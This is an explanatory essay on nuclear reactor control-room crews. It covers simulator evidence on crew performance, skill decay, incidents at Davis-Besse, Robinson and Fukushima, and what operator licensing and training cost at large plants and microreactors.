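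Companies sometimes try to replace an automatic system with an operator, perhaps because the equipment has become unreliable. In 1997 the NRC warned them that such a change can need its approval. The warning was sensible, because adding a step to a procedure is much cheaper than repairing a pump, and the step looks like a solution even if nobody has timed how long operators take to carry it out.

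### A reactor that can wait three days

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 so that nobody would have to act for 72 hours after any accident that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. Two AP1000s run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and others run in China.

If the primary circuit leaks, tanks of borated water drain into it. Valves then open to lower the pressure until a much larger tank inside the containment can drain in by gravity. Steam from the core condenses on the steel containment wall and runs back down. A tank on the roof holds about three days' supply of water to cool the outside of the wall. None of this needs a pump or a diesel generator, although several valves have to open and batteries have to power the signals.

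The AP1000 also automates the dilution task in the example above. When the neutron count rises quickly enough in a shut-down reactor, the protection system closes the valves that supply clean water.

A single AP1000 still needs two senior operators and two reactor operators whenever it runs, the same as a reactor from the 1970s. The owner of Vogtle had to train and license these operators on a simulator. According to the NRC, the control room's design was unfinished when the company needed to start examining candidates, so the simulator couldn't yet qualify as a replica of the plant. The company asked for special approval to use it for the examinations in the meantime.

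People who favor keeping the crew can point out that the 72 hours apply only to design accidents in which the safety systems work. A software fault could stop the main protection system from sending its signals. The AP1000 has a separate backup system with control room switches wired directly to the equipment, but somebody has to be there to use them. Larger disasters may also fall outside the design. Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC has required plants to plan for losing both all alternating-current power and normal cooling. For passive designs like the AP1000, the plan must cover loss of access to the normal heat sink, and the plant must be able to keep the core cool indefinitely. After three days, people have to refill the roof tank or find another source of water.

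Crews can also prevent long outages caused by the plant's own safety systems. Draining a large tank into the containment would keep the core safe but could put the reactor out of service for months. If operators can stop a small leak or restore an ordinary pump early on, the plant may never need the last stages of its safety systems. Operators also handle routine startups, shutdowns and tests, where they don't have three days to act.

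The case against a full crew is that the minimum numbers came from reactors in which a wrong decision could ruin the core within hours. At an AP1000, more people could come in from home before anyone had to act. Operators can also do harm by interfering, as they did at Three Mile Island. At a passive plant, they have less reason to intervene and fewer chances to practice doing it well. In staffing guidance that the NRC issued in 2005, Persensky, Szabo and colleagues expected advanced automation to change the size and roles of control room crews.

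The 72 hours are a good reason to let help arrive later but a weaker reason to require less skill, because the accidents that would still need people are the ones the designers didn't plan for, which are the hardest to diagnose. A smaller crew on site, with well-trained operators on call, might be enough for the accidents the plant was designed to handle. Before relying on this arrangement, a company would have to show that the crew could also manage a bad startup or a failed protection system, when there may be only minutes to act.

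## How trained crews perform in simulator studies and real emergencies

Safety analyses assume that crews will act in time, so analysts need to know how often crews fail. Serious accidents are too rare to show this, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. Licensed crews rarely fail to handle an accident they have practiced, but they fail much more often when an instrument gives a wrong reading or one fault hides another.

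### Fourteen crews at the Halden simulator

Engineers who calculate a plant's risk have to estimate how likely people are to get a task wrong. They call this human reliability analysis (HRA), and their many methods often give different estimates. In the International HRA Empirical Study, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran simulated accidents with licensed crews, and teams of analysts who hadn't seen the results tried to predict them.

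Fourteen crews took part in the fall of 2006, each with a supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant. According to the study's *Phase 2 Report* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011), the crew members who answered a question about their careers had worked at their plant for 21 years on average. The crews normally practiced a steam generator tube rupture twice a year, but the simulator modeled a different plant and used computer screens instead of the panels they knew. Each crew first trained on it for about eight hours, though the unfamiliar equipment may still have slowed them down.

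The crews faced two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. In a tube rupture, radioactive primary water leaks into a steam generator. The crew has to find the leaking generator and isolate it, then cool the primary circuit and lower its pressure to slow the leak. In the simple version, radiation alarms point to the right generator. In the complex version, a steam pipe breaks at almost the same moment and the radiation readings fail. Later, the relief valve the crew used to lower the pressure doesn't close completely. The valve's indicator correctly showed it open for half the crews and wrongly showed it closed for the other half.

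The other accident was a total loss of feedwater, which leaves the steam generators to boil dry. The crew's last resort is "feed and bleed", in which they pump cold water into the primary circuit and let hot water and steam out through the pressurizer's relief valves. The procedure called for this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges stuck somewhat above 12% while the generators emptied.

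*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2016) gives the failure counts. A simulator problem left feedwater results for only ten crews.

| Task | Simple version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 failed | 7 of 14 failed |
| Cool the primary circuit quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
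| Lower its pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Close the backup valve within 5 minutes when the indicator shows "open" | – | 0 of 7 |
| Close the backup valve within 5 minutes when the indicator shows "closed" | – | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators dry out | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start feed and bleed within 25 minutes of dryout, after missing the first deadline | – | 0 of 7 |

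The extra faults mostly affected diagnosis. Once a crew knew which generator was leaking, cooling the plant was no harder in the complex version.

The relief valve result is troubling because the simulated failure defeated the NRC's remedy after Three Mile Island, an indicator that senses the valve itself. The crews had other evidence, such as a pressure that didn't rise as it should and a discharge tank that kept filling. But the leak was small, and five minutes is little time to start doubting an instrument. The crews might still have found the leak later.

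In the feedwater accident, seven crews waited for a reading that could not appear. Liao and colleagues saw some operators follow a procedure word for word even when this worked against a goal they understood well. Following the text takes less mental effort under stress, which is an advantage when the instruments are right. Soon after missing the deadline, all seven crews did start feed and bleed to cool the core.

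These counts are better for comparing tasks than for estimating how often crews fail in general. Even a task with no failures in 14 tries could have a true failure rate as high as 19%, at the 95% confidence limit. The researchers also made the complex accidents unusually difficult and in several cases set stricter deadlines than a plant's risk analysis would.

The analysts' predictions were not very good. Their estimates of the chance of failure on the tube rupture tasks differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even with the highest and lowest estimates excluded. Many analysts were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some were too pessimistic about feed and bleed because they assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline would be more likely to miss the second. The standard calculations may badly understate how hard it is to recognize a false reading, so a safety analysis that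 relies on a crew to do so should be based on tests with crews.

### Four crews in Texas

In the later US study, four crews from the South Texas Project nuclear plant used their own training simulator. This removed the problem of unfamiliar equipment, but four crews is a very small sample.

One accident began with the loss of all main feedwater pumps. Three of the four emergency feedwater pumps then failed. The fourth appeared to deliver full flow, but a valve in the wrong position diverted the water before it reached the steam generators. According to the NRC's report on the US study, all four crews scrammed the reactor by hand within 51 seconds. They started feed and bleed 10 to 17 minutes later, well within the 45-minute limit.

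The crews had an advantage because the plant had previously found such valves in the wrong position, and all of them had trained on similar situations. Three crews suspected the valve and sent someone to check it. The fourth never discovered the valve problem but started feed and bleed sooner than the others because it acted on the falling water level, as symptom-based procedures are meant to have crews do. However, the water-level gauges were working. At Halden, where those gauges failed, most crews were late.

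As the Texas crews recovered from the loss of feedwater, the instructors ruptured a tube in the steam generator that each crew was refilling, so the rising water level looked like a result of the refilling. Three of the four crews failed to isolate the generator and control the pressure within 40 minutes. Two of those three still kept the pressure low enough to prevent a release through the generator's relief valve. The third crew misread a condition in its procedure and left an injection pump running, and the valve opened about 43 minutes after the rupture.

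The crews usually knew about the leak well before they had fully dealt with it. Three crews could not go straight to the tube rupture procedure because another emergency procedure had a higher priority. Two crews used their own knowledge to isolate the steam generator without waiting for the written step. Procedures can protect a crew from a wrong diagnosis, but they can also delay a crew that has already made the right one. This is a reason to keep teaching operators why each step is there.

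In another accident, none of the four crews protected the seals on the main coolant pumps in time. An electrical panel failed, setting off many alarms and forcing the operators to control several systems by hand. After the reactor scrammed, the pumps lost both sources of cooling for their seals. The crews had to stop the pumps and start a backup supply before the seals overheated, or primary water might leak out through them. The panel failure was unrelated to the seals, but it kept the crews too busy to act soon enough.

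Three crews also completed a simple tube rupture scenario, and all three succeeded. With so few crews, the exact fractions mean little. But the contrast between the simple and complex accidents matches the one at Halden, even though the operators, control room and faults were different.

### What ordinary training records add

Experiments like these are too expensive to repeat often. Since 2012 the NRC has also collected results from routine simulator training through SACADA, software that instructors use to write scenarios and record how crews perform. The NRC provides it free, and plants join voluntarily. According to *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018), whose title refers to human error probability, the designers realized early on that no training department would use the software unless it made instructors' work easier.

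In *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA*, Chang, Franklin and Criscione (2016) analyzed 7,042 results, each for one crew performing one task. Evaluators rated 89 of them (about 1.3%) unsatisfactory. The unsatisfactory rate was lowest for noticing and monitoring (0.7%) and highest for operating equipment (1.8%), with diagnosis at 1.6%.

The 1.3% differs from the chance that a crew will fail in an accident. It is too pessimistic in some ways, because instructors fail crews for harmless mistakes. One crew was slow to change procedures when the core overheated, but the supervisor caught the mistake and it didn't affect control of the plant. The figure is too optimistic in other ways, because crews in training expect something to go wrong and handling an accident takes many separate tasks. *Analyses Methods and Pilot Applications of SACADA Database* (Azarm, Kim and colleagues, 2018) divides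 one feed-and-bleed operation into 11 critical tasks and estimates less than a 1% chance of failure for each, but about 4% for the whole operation.

A larger set of 25,784 results from Azarm and colleagues shows where failures concentrate. Among actions at the controls with none of the difficult conditions they singled out, 14 of 1,970 (0.7%) were unsatisfactory. The rate was 13 in 96 (nearly 14%) when the crew had to allow for an earlier failure or discovery and the action could not be undone. Either condition alone seems to have made little difference. Excluding actions that met both conditions leaves no failures in 178 reversible actions where the crew had to make such an allowance, and 3 in 576 irreversible actions where it did not.

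I would be wary of the 14%, since several crews run each scenario and a few hard tasks could account for all 13 failures.

Azarm and colleagues also chose these conditions partly because the results for them stood out, which tends to exaggerate a difference. But the pattern agrees with the experiments, which also found that crews have the most trouble when earlier faults change what the right action is.

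In its HuREX project, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute studies individual errors by classifying what each operator did in recordings and logs of training sessions. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) used 223 of these records in *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*. Operators made 2 errors in 2,291 checks of an indicator's state. Supervisors left out 52 of 845 orders to operate equipment. Crews got 8 of 31 diagnoses (26%) wrong when they had to find a cause without explicit guidance from a procedure. Many of these wrong diagnoses came in urgent situations where neither the procedures nor the instruments pointed to the cause, so the 26% applies to hard cases, not to diagnosis in general.

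Digital control rooms change which mistakes crews catch. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) compared Korean records from digital control rooms and rooms with conventional panels. Crews in the digital rooms corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering information, against 6 of 17 in the conventional rooms. But they corrected only 10 of 77 errors in operating equipment, against 9 of 20. Park and colleagues suggest that large shared displays help crews correct information-gathering errors, and that navigating between screens makes operating errors harder to correct. A colleague's wrong mouse click may also be harder to notice than a hand on the wrong switch.

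Park and colleagues also report one of the few direct comparisons between licensed operators and people with much less training. In separate experiments, 36 licensed operators and 36 nuclear engineering students each worked alone on two simplified simulators. On the simpler one, the students made errors in 0.9% of opportunities and the operators in 0.6%. On the more complex one, the students stayed at about 0.9%, while the operators' rate fell to 0.3%. Operators' expertise seems to matter more as the simulator becomes more like a plant. The comparison can't show how much of that expertise comes from requalification rather than initial training, years on the job, or the selection of capable people.

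### How skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes skill decay a problem. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to take over when the automation fails. Those people have had little practice because the automation has been doing the work. They also take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than an ordinary operator would.

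Bainbridge noted that people who stop controlling a process by hand become clumsier at it. They also find it harder to recall what they know about the process, since people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often. She warned that the first generation of automated plants depended on skills its operators had built up under manual control, and that later operators wouldn't have them. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

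Stephen Casner and colleagues tested part of her argument in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much of the automation was available. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, even when they said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

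This is worrying for control rooms because a reactor operator's job involves little delicate handwork, and most of what a crew does in an emergency resembles the tasks at which the pilots were weaker. A false level gauge is also quite similar to a failed flight instrument. However, reactor crews work from detailed procedures, check one another and train every few weeks, so they may lose less skill than the pilots did. The study also tested its sixteen pilots only once, so it can't show how fast their skills faded.

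Research on other tasks gives a rough idea of how fast skills fade without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. People had lost very little right after training, but after more than a year without practice their average performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Most of these people had learned a single task for an experiment, whereas reactor operators have years of related experience, so the figure probably overstates what an operator would lose in a year.

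There is little direct evidence on reactor crews. Kim and colleagues estimated that the odds of a supervisor leaving out an order were about 96% lower if the scenario was in the crew's current training program. But they had few errors to work with, warned that several of their estimates were exaggerated, and hadn't assigned crews to training at random. Their finding and the Texas crews' success with the misplaced valve both suggest that recent, specific practice helps. Neither shows whether a crew that last rehearsed an accident 20 months ago is noticeably worse than one that rehearsed it two months ago, which a regulator would need to know to set the length of the training cycle.

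### Twelve minutes without feedwater

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, had a more dangerous accident on June 9, 1985. The NRC's investigators described it in *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985).

At 1:35 a.m., with the reactor at 90% power, one of the two main feedwater pumps shut down. The reactor scrammed, and a false signal then cut off the steam that drove the other pump. An operator saw the water level in the steam generators falling and tried to start emergency feedwater before the automatic system did, but pressed the wrong pair of buttons. Those buttons, meant for a broken steam pipe, closed the valves that supplied both steam generators. The two emergency pumps then ran too fast and shut down automatically.

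A colleague noticed the mistake within about a minute and reset the system. The valves should have reopened, but they didn't. Operators ran to the equipment, opened the valves by hand and worked to restart the pumps. The assistant shift supervisor got a smaller electric pump running in about four minutes, which required opening several valves and replacing fuses in different parts of the plant. Water reached the steam generators again after roughly 12 minutes without any.

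By then the generators were essentially dry, and the emergency procedure called for feed and bleed. The shift supervisor held off because it would have spilled radioactive water into the containment and the operators seemed close to restoring feedwater. The plant's post-1979 safety display wasn't working. Waiting turned out well, but it was risky, because if the pumps had taken much longer to restart, the crew would have begun feed and bleed with less water left in the primary circuit. Most of the Halden crews in the complex feedwater accident were also late, but for a different reason.

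The pressurizer relief valve stuck open again that night. This time an operator closed the block valve as a precaution, applying the most important lesson from the 1977 and 1979 events.

The crew worsened the accident by pressing the wrong buttons, which isolated the steam generators, but the equipment should have let them undo the mistake in seconds. The investigators counted more than a dozen malfunctions and blamed the event mainly on the company's poor maintenance. The crew saved the core largely because they knew where the valves were, which doors were locked, and how to bring back a pump that had been taken out of service. A control room simulator can't teach much of that, which is a good reason to keep the in-plant walk-through tasks and to count equipment operators as part of the human backup.

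### A fire at Robinson

On March 28, 2010, an electrical cable failed and caught fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. A circuit breaker that should have isolated the fault didn't open, so the disturbance spread, one of the main coolant pumps lost power, and the reactor scrammed.

The automatic systems shut the reactor down properly, but the crew handled the next few hours poorly. They were slow to recognize that steam escaping through drain valves that had stayed open was cooling the primary circuit too fast. They were also slow to notice that the coolant pumps' seals were losing their cooling. About four hours after the first fire, operators reset an electrical relay without isolating the damaged equipment, which sent power back into the fault and started a second fire.

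The NRC's inspection team traced part of this to training. A valve in the seals' cooling system had closed when the plant briefly lost power, but the same valve stayed open in the simulator. Operators who had rehearsed a loss of power there had no reason to expect it to close. The NRC also cited the company for weaknesses in how it trained crews to use their emergency procedures.

Robinson's crew was busy with an electrical failure while the pump seals lost cooling, and all four crews in the US study failed to handle the same combination. That makes the experiment harder to dismiss as contrived. The Robinson event also shows that requalification can pass an error on to every crew at a plant, because they all practice on one simulator. A valve modeled wrongly in its software is much like a programming error shared by every channel of a protection system. Somebody had to compare the simulator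 with the plant to find the error, and better operators wouldn't have fixed it.

The core was not damaged. The plant had more than one way to cool the seals, and the crew eventually restored enough cooling. Most real emergencies at US plants also end without core damage. This is reassuring about the plants but makes the crews hard to judge, because a mediocre response and an excellent one can produce the same outcome.

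### Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck two neighboring Japanese plants owned by Tokyo Electric Power. Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down, but all four at Fukushima Daini survived.

Unit 1 at Daiichi had an unusual cooling system called an isolation condenser. Steam from the reactor rises into pipes that run through a tank of water, condenses, and flows back by gravity, so the system needs no pump. It started automatically after the earthquake. The crew then stopped and restarted it several times because a procedure limited how fast they could cool the reactor. It happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all electrical power, including to the instruments.

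Japan's government investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had ever operated the isolation condenser in a real event. The crew couldn't see whether its valves were open. The design made things worse, because the logic that protects against a broken pipe signaled the valves to close when the control power failed. Managers in the plant's emergency center still believed the system was cooling the reactor. At about 6:18 p.m. some indicator lights came back, and the crew opened the valves and saw a little steam outside. When the steam stopped, they closed a valve again because they feared the tank had run dry, and they didn't reopen it for about three hours.

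The crew had never really acquired the skill, so this was not purely a case of skill decay. More practice would probably have helped them recognize much earlier that the system wasn't working, because people who had seen it run would have known how much steam to expect. It is much less certain that this would have saved the reactor. Some of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them, and they may have been partly closed. In Tokyo Electric's own analysis, the fuel started to overheat seriously before 7 p.m., so the crew had perhaps three hours to work out what had happened, in the dark and without instruments.

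Daini, about 12 kilometers to the south, kept one outside power line, and its control rooms kept their lights and gauges. But three of its four reactors lost the seawater pumps that carry away decay heat. *How the Other Fukushima Plant Survived* (Ranjay Gulati, Charles Casto and Charlotte Krontiris, 2014) describes the response of the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, and his staff. While operators kept the cores covered with other pumps, about 200 people laid about nine kilometers of heavy temporary cable by hand in roughly 30 hours. They connected it to surviving power supplies and replaced damaged motors. When the pressure at Unit 1 began to rise faster than at Unit 2, they changed the order of the work. By March 15 all four reactors were in cold shutdown.

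Nobody had rehearsed this response, which depended on people who knew the plant well, could see what the reactors were doing, and had enough hands and spare parts. A simulator retest covers only some of that. The difference between the two plants is also weaker evidence of the quality of their crews than it may seem, because Daini's staff could read their instruments and most of Daiichi's staff couldn't. The more useful lesson for designing manual backup is that even skilled people can do little without power for a few gauges.

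### Did requalification make plants safer?

US plants have far fewer serious events than they did when the NRC tightened its training rules. According to industry figures, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic scrams a year in 1980. By the late 1990s, many reactors went a year without one. Events that might have led to core damage also became rarer, and both trends continued after 2000.

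The NRC expected better simulators to contribute. In its evaluation of the simulator items in the post-1979 action plan, the agency reasoned that more faithful simulators would reduce operator error and so prevent some core melts. That was a forecast. To check it, someone would have to separate the effect of requalification from everything else that changed in the same years, and plenty did:

- Plants replaced unreliable equipment and changed settings that had caused needless scrams.
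- Crews got symptom-based emergency procedures.
- Companies improved their maintenance, and in 1991 the NRC issued a rule that made them monitor how well it worked.
- INPO and the NRC spread news of one plant's problems to the others.
- Refuelings became less frequent, which meant fewer startups and shutdowns.
- Some of the worst plants closed, and larger companies bought others.

The number of scrams is a poor measure of how well requalification works, because most scrams begin with an equipment fault or a mistake during maintenance or testing, and the crew's emergency skills matter only afterward. Much of the fall in scrams also came during the 1980s, while the 1987 rule gave companies until 1991 to have their simulators ready for the required tests. A weaker form of requalification had existed since 1973, so the years before the rule don't give a clean comparison.

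In a study for the NRC, Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues (2002) examined risky operating events in which human performance had been a major factor. Earlier mistakes in design or maintenance, or in failing to fix known problems, were about four times as common as mistakes made during the response. If that held more widely, better maintenance and engineering could reduce serious events more than better control room crews could. But counting errors doesn't show how much harm each one did, and a single wrong decision in the control room can defeat several engineered safeguards, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979.

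Requalification probably prevented some bad outcomes. Crews do better on faults they have rehearsed, licensed operators outperform students, and the crew at Davis-Besse knew to close the block valve. But none of this evidence measures the size of the effect. Nearly all US plants adopted the main reforms within a few years of each other, leaving no comparison group.

A company could measure fairly cheaply how quickly crews' skills fade and whether the present interval between rehearsals is too long or needlessly short. For accidents that crews rehearse only every two years, it could randomly assign crews to be tested six months, one year or two years after a rehearsal, and have evaluators grade recordings of the tests without knowing which crew was which. Several plants would have to pool their results, since each has only about half a dozen crews. The study wouldn't show how many accidents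 requalification has prevented.

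## What the regime costs

Nobody publishes a full account of what it costs to license and retest reactor operators. The NRC publishes its fees and estimates how many hours it takes to comply with its licensing rules. Companies' budgets cover the larger costs, which are trainees' pay, instructors, simulators and the people who cover for crews in training. The total for a large plant with one reactor is roughly $10 million a year, or a little over a dollar per megawatt-hour. The same program would cost more than the electricity from a very small reactor is worth.

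### Paperwork and fees

Reporting and recordkeeping are the best-documented burden of the regime, and one of the smallest. The NRC's *Information Collection* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register of January 26, estimates that this work under Part 55 takes 94 respondents 171,299 hours a year, or about 1,820 hours each. That average understates the hours at power plants, because 31 of the respondents run research or other non-power reactors, to which the NRC assigned less than 1% of the hours in a line-by-line estimate from 2019. If that share still holds, each of the 63 power plant programs spends about 2,700 hours a year.

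The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) puts the total cost at $54.3 million, using the $317 fee for an hour of the NRC's own staff time, which includes the agency's overhead. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026), a study of the costs and savings of Part 53, uses $158 for an hour of staff time without overhead. At that rate, a power plant's 2,700 hours cost about $430,000 instead of $860,000.

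In the 2019 estimate, most of this work was writing licensing examinations, which took 59% of the hours, at 2,500 hours per examination. Companies spent another 1,270 hours supporting each requalification inspection, held every two years, while the NRC itself spent only 96 hours. The 2026 cuts in inspection will therefore save companies little unless they also reduce the material companies have to assemble.

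By the same estimate, a company would save money by having the NRC write its examination. When the company writes it, the company spends 2,500 hours and the NRC spends 400. When the NRC writes it, the company spends 1,250 hours and the NRC spends 700. The company would pay about $100,000 for the 300 extra NRC hours at the 2026 rate, but save 1,250 hours of its own, worth nearly $200,000 at $158 an hour. Yet companies wrote about nine in ten of the examinations, so either the estimates are off or companies will pay to control the schedule and the draft.

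The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the hourly rate from $318 to $337. At that rate, the roughly 82 hours a year that inspectors spent on requalification at a typical site would cost about $28,000. The NRC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $9.2 million and 40 staff for examinations and license applications. The $9.2 million works out to about $97,000 for each of the 95 reactors the NRC expects to be running. Companies also pay an annual fee of $5.55 million per reactor, but that covers the NRC's work in general, and very little of it goes to operator licensing.

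### New operators and the trainees who drop out

Published figures for the cost of initial training are scarce. Nuclear News' *Southern Nuclear's Operator Jump Start* (2011) gives the most useful ones, which are estimates from GSE Systems, a simulator company that ran a screening course for future trainees and so had a commercial interest in the subject. GSE put salary and benefits at about $350,000 per trainee for a course of 18 to 24 months. In 2009, about 60% of the people who started such courses earned a license. A class of 15 would therefore lose six people, which would cost $2.1 million in pay, or more than $3 million with overtime, instructors and lost simulator time.

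Each new license cost about $583,000 in trainees' pay, including pay for those who dropped out ($350,000 ÷ 0.6). Consumer prices have risen by roughly half since 2010, so that would be around $875,000 today. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a trainee cost at least $175,000 a year in 2010 and because GSE had a reason to make dropouts look expensive.

The NRC tested 502 applicants at commercial plants in fiscal year 2016, and about 95% passed. If the pass rate was similar in 2009, the 60% figure suggests that more than a third of each class left before the licensing examination.

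The course at Duke Energy's six plants used to take between 15 and 24 months and now takes 12, according to *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI). Going from 18 months to 12 would cut the pay per trainee by a third if the same share of the class finished. NEI reports that Duke lowered its costs but doesn't say by how much.

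### Paying crews to train

For people who already have licenses, the main cost is their time. The staffing needed for one position follows from the hours in a year and illustrative figures for pay and leave.

Someone has to fill each licensed position for all 8,760 hours of the year. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours and might take 240 of them as vacation or sick leave, which leaves 1,840. One position therefore needs about 4.8 people, and the four that the NRC requires at a single running reactor need 19. If each person also spends one week in six in training, only about 1,490 hours remain, and the four positions need between 23 and 24 people.

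Training therefore requires four or five more people, about one extra crew. At $250,000 each for pay and benefits, they cost $1.1 million a year. Listing operators' requalification hours as a separate cost would count the same money twice, because the extra crew is there to cover those hours.

### A yearly total

The table combines these figures for a plant with one large reactor. The instructor and simulator figures are assumptions, and the total is illustrative.

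| Item | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra crew for requalification | $1.1 million | The staffing calculation above |
| Initial training | $4.1 million | 4.7 new licenses a year at $875,000 |
| Instructors | $3.0 million | Assumes 15 people at $200,000 |
| Simulator | $1.8 million | Assumes $15 million spread over 20 years, plus $1 million a year for upkeep |
| Examination writing, inspection support and records | $0.4 million | 2,700 hours at $158 |
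| NRC examinations and inspections | $0.1 million | The fees above |
| **Total** | **$10.5 million** | |

The figure of 4.7 licenses per reactor comes from dividing the 2016 examination results by the roughly 100 reactors then running. Some of those applicants were reactor operators seeking a senior license. The table leaves out equipment operators, who also train. It also leaves out the basic crew of 19, which would cost another $4.8 million and which a plant would need even without licensing.

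The licensing rules' share of the $10.5 million is harder to estimate. The $0.5 million in the last two rows is mostly the direct cost of government licensing. The rest pays for training. A company that owns a plant worth billions of dollars would do a lot of that training anyway, and its insurer and INPO would insist on it. But few plants had their own simulator before the NRC required simulator tests, so some owners would probably spend much less if free to choose.

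### Large plants and microreactors

The cost of each unit of electricity depends on how much the plant produces:

**Cost per megawatt-hour = yearly program cost ÷ yearly output**

A 1,000-megawatt plant that produces 92% of its maximum output generates about 8.06 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 × 8,760 × 0.92). A 5-megawatt microreactor running at the same percentage generates about 40,300. The last row of the table shows an illustrative higher figure for a company with larger crews or better-paid staff.

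| Yearly cost | 1,000-megawatt plant | 5-megawatt microreactor |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million (examinations, inspections and records) | $0.06 | $12 |
| $10.5 million (the whole program) | $1.30 | $261 |
| $15.3 million (the program and the basic crew) | $1.90 | $380 |
| $18 million (higher estimate) | $2.23 | $447 |

At the large plant, no plausible error in the inputs would change the program's cost per megawatt-hour much. If 90% of trainees earned a license instead of 60%, the program would cost about 17 cents less per megawatt-hour. If the simulator cost twice as much, the program would cost about 22 cents more.

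Nearly every version of the program is too expensive for the microreactor. US households pay less than $200 per megawatt-hour on average for electricity delivered to their homes. Even a program at a tenth of the full program's cost would add $26 per megawatt-hour, or $48 if the reactor ran only half the time. A reactor would need a capacity of at least 130 megawatts to keep the cost of the full program below $10 per megawatt-hour.

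A microreactor wouldn't need the full program and could have a simpler simulator and fewer instructors. But the number of people needed to fill one position around the clock doesn't depend on the reactor's size. With training weeks included, it takes nearly six people, who would cost about $1.5 million a year, or $36 per megawatt-hour. Cheaper courses and tests can't solve that problem, so several reactors would have to share an operator. Power Magazine reports that a proposed NRC rule, Part 57, could allow this.

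*Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, warns that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main cost for smaller ones. The arithmetic supports this for the smallest reactors. But at 300 megawatts, the full program would cost about $4.30 per megawatt-hour, which is unwelcome but probably wouldn't decide whether the plant gets built.

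The NRC assumed that half of the plants it expected under Part 53 would qualify to use generally licensed reactor operators, and estimated that simpler operator training would save those plants $15.6 million. The other half would save $3.4 million from training programs scaled to their design. Each figure is a total for all the plants in that half over their lifetimes, with future savings discounted at 7% a year. Both are smaller than the roughly $30 million the NRC expected to be saved by each of the changes to the earthquake and cybersecurity requirements. But the comparison understates what small plants save on operators, because the NRC had already assumed smaller crews for them. The NRC also left out microreactors, whose developers it expected to apply under a separate rule.

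The NRC already adjusts its annual fees for reactor size. The full fee of $5.55 million would come to $138 per megawatt-hour for a 5-megawatt reactor, so small modular reactors pay a variable fee instead, with a lower scale for the smallest. No small modular reactors were operating in fiscal year 2026.

### Weighing the cost against an accident

The cleanup at Three Mile Island lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, or $2 billion to $3 billion in today's dollars. The owners also lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to it, stayed shut until October 1985. If electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant would lose about $2.6 billion in sales during an outage of that length, roughly as much as the cleanup cost in today's dollars.

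Shorter outages also matter. At the same price, the plant loses $1.2 million for every day it is shut down, so the $10.5 million program costs about as much as nine days of lost output. A crew that avoids one unnecessary three-day shutdown each year would cover about a third of that cost.

For severe accidents, the program pays for itself if:

**(yearly chance of an accident without the program − yearly chance with it) × loss from an accident > yearly program cost**

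Nobody knows either chance well. US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years in total by the 1979 accident, the first core melt at a large US plant. They have since run for more than 4,500 reactor-years without another. If the true risk fell from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, the program would have to account for the share of that drop shown in the table to justify its cost.

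| Loss from one accident | Reduction in yearly risk that would pay for the program | Share of the improvement since 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (cleanup only) | 1 in 290 | More than all of it |
| $10 billion (with the lost plant and long outages) | 1 in 950 | 58% |
| $150 billion (an accident like Fukushima) | 1 in 14,000 | 4% |

Whether the program pays for itself by preventing accidents depends mostly on which losses count. It can't if the only loss is the cleanup. If the loss is $10 billion, training would have to account for more than half of the improvement, which is hard to believe because procedures, equipment and maintenance also improved in those years. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and for a loss that large even a modest contribution from training would be enough. But the starting risk of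 1 in 500 is based on one accident, which is very weak evidence, and a lower starting risk would weaken the case for the program.

US law limits what the nuclear industry has to pay in damages after an accident, so other people would bear part of the loss from a very large one. A company that counted only its own losses could reasonably spend less on training than the public would want, which is a good argument for making the program compulsory.

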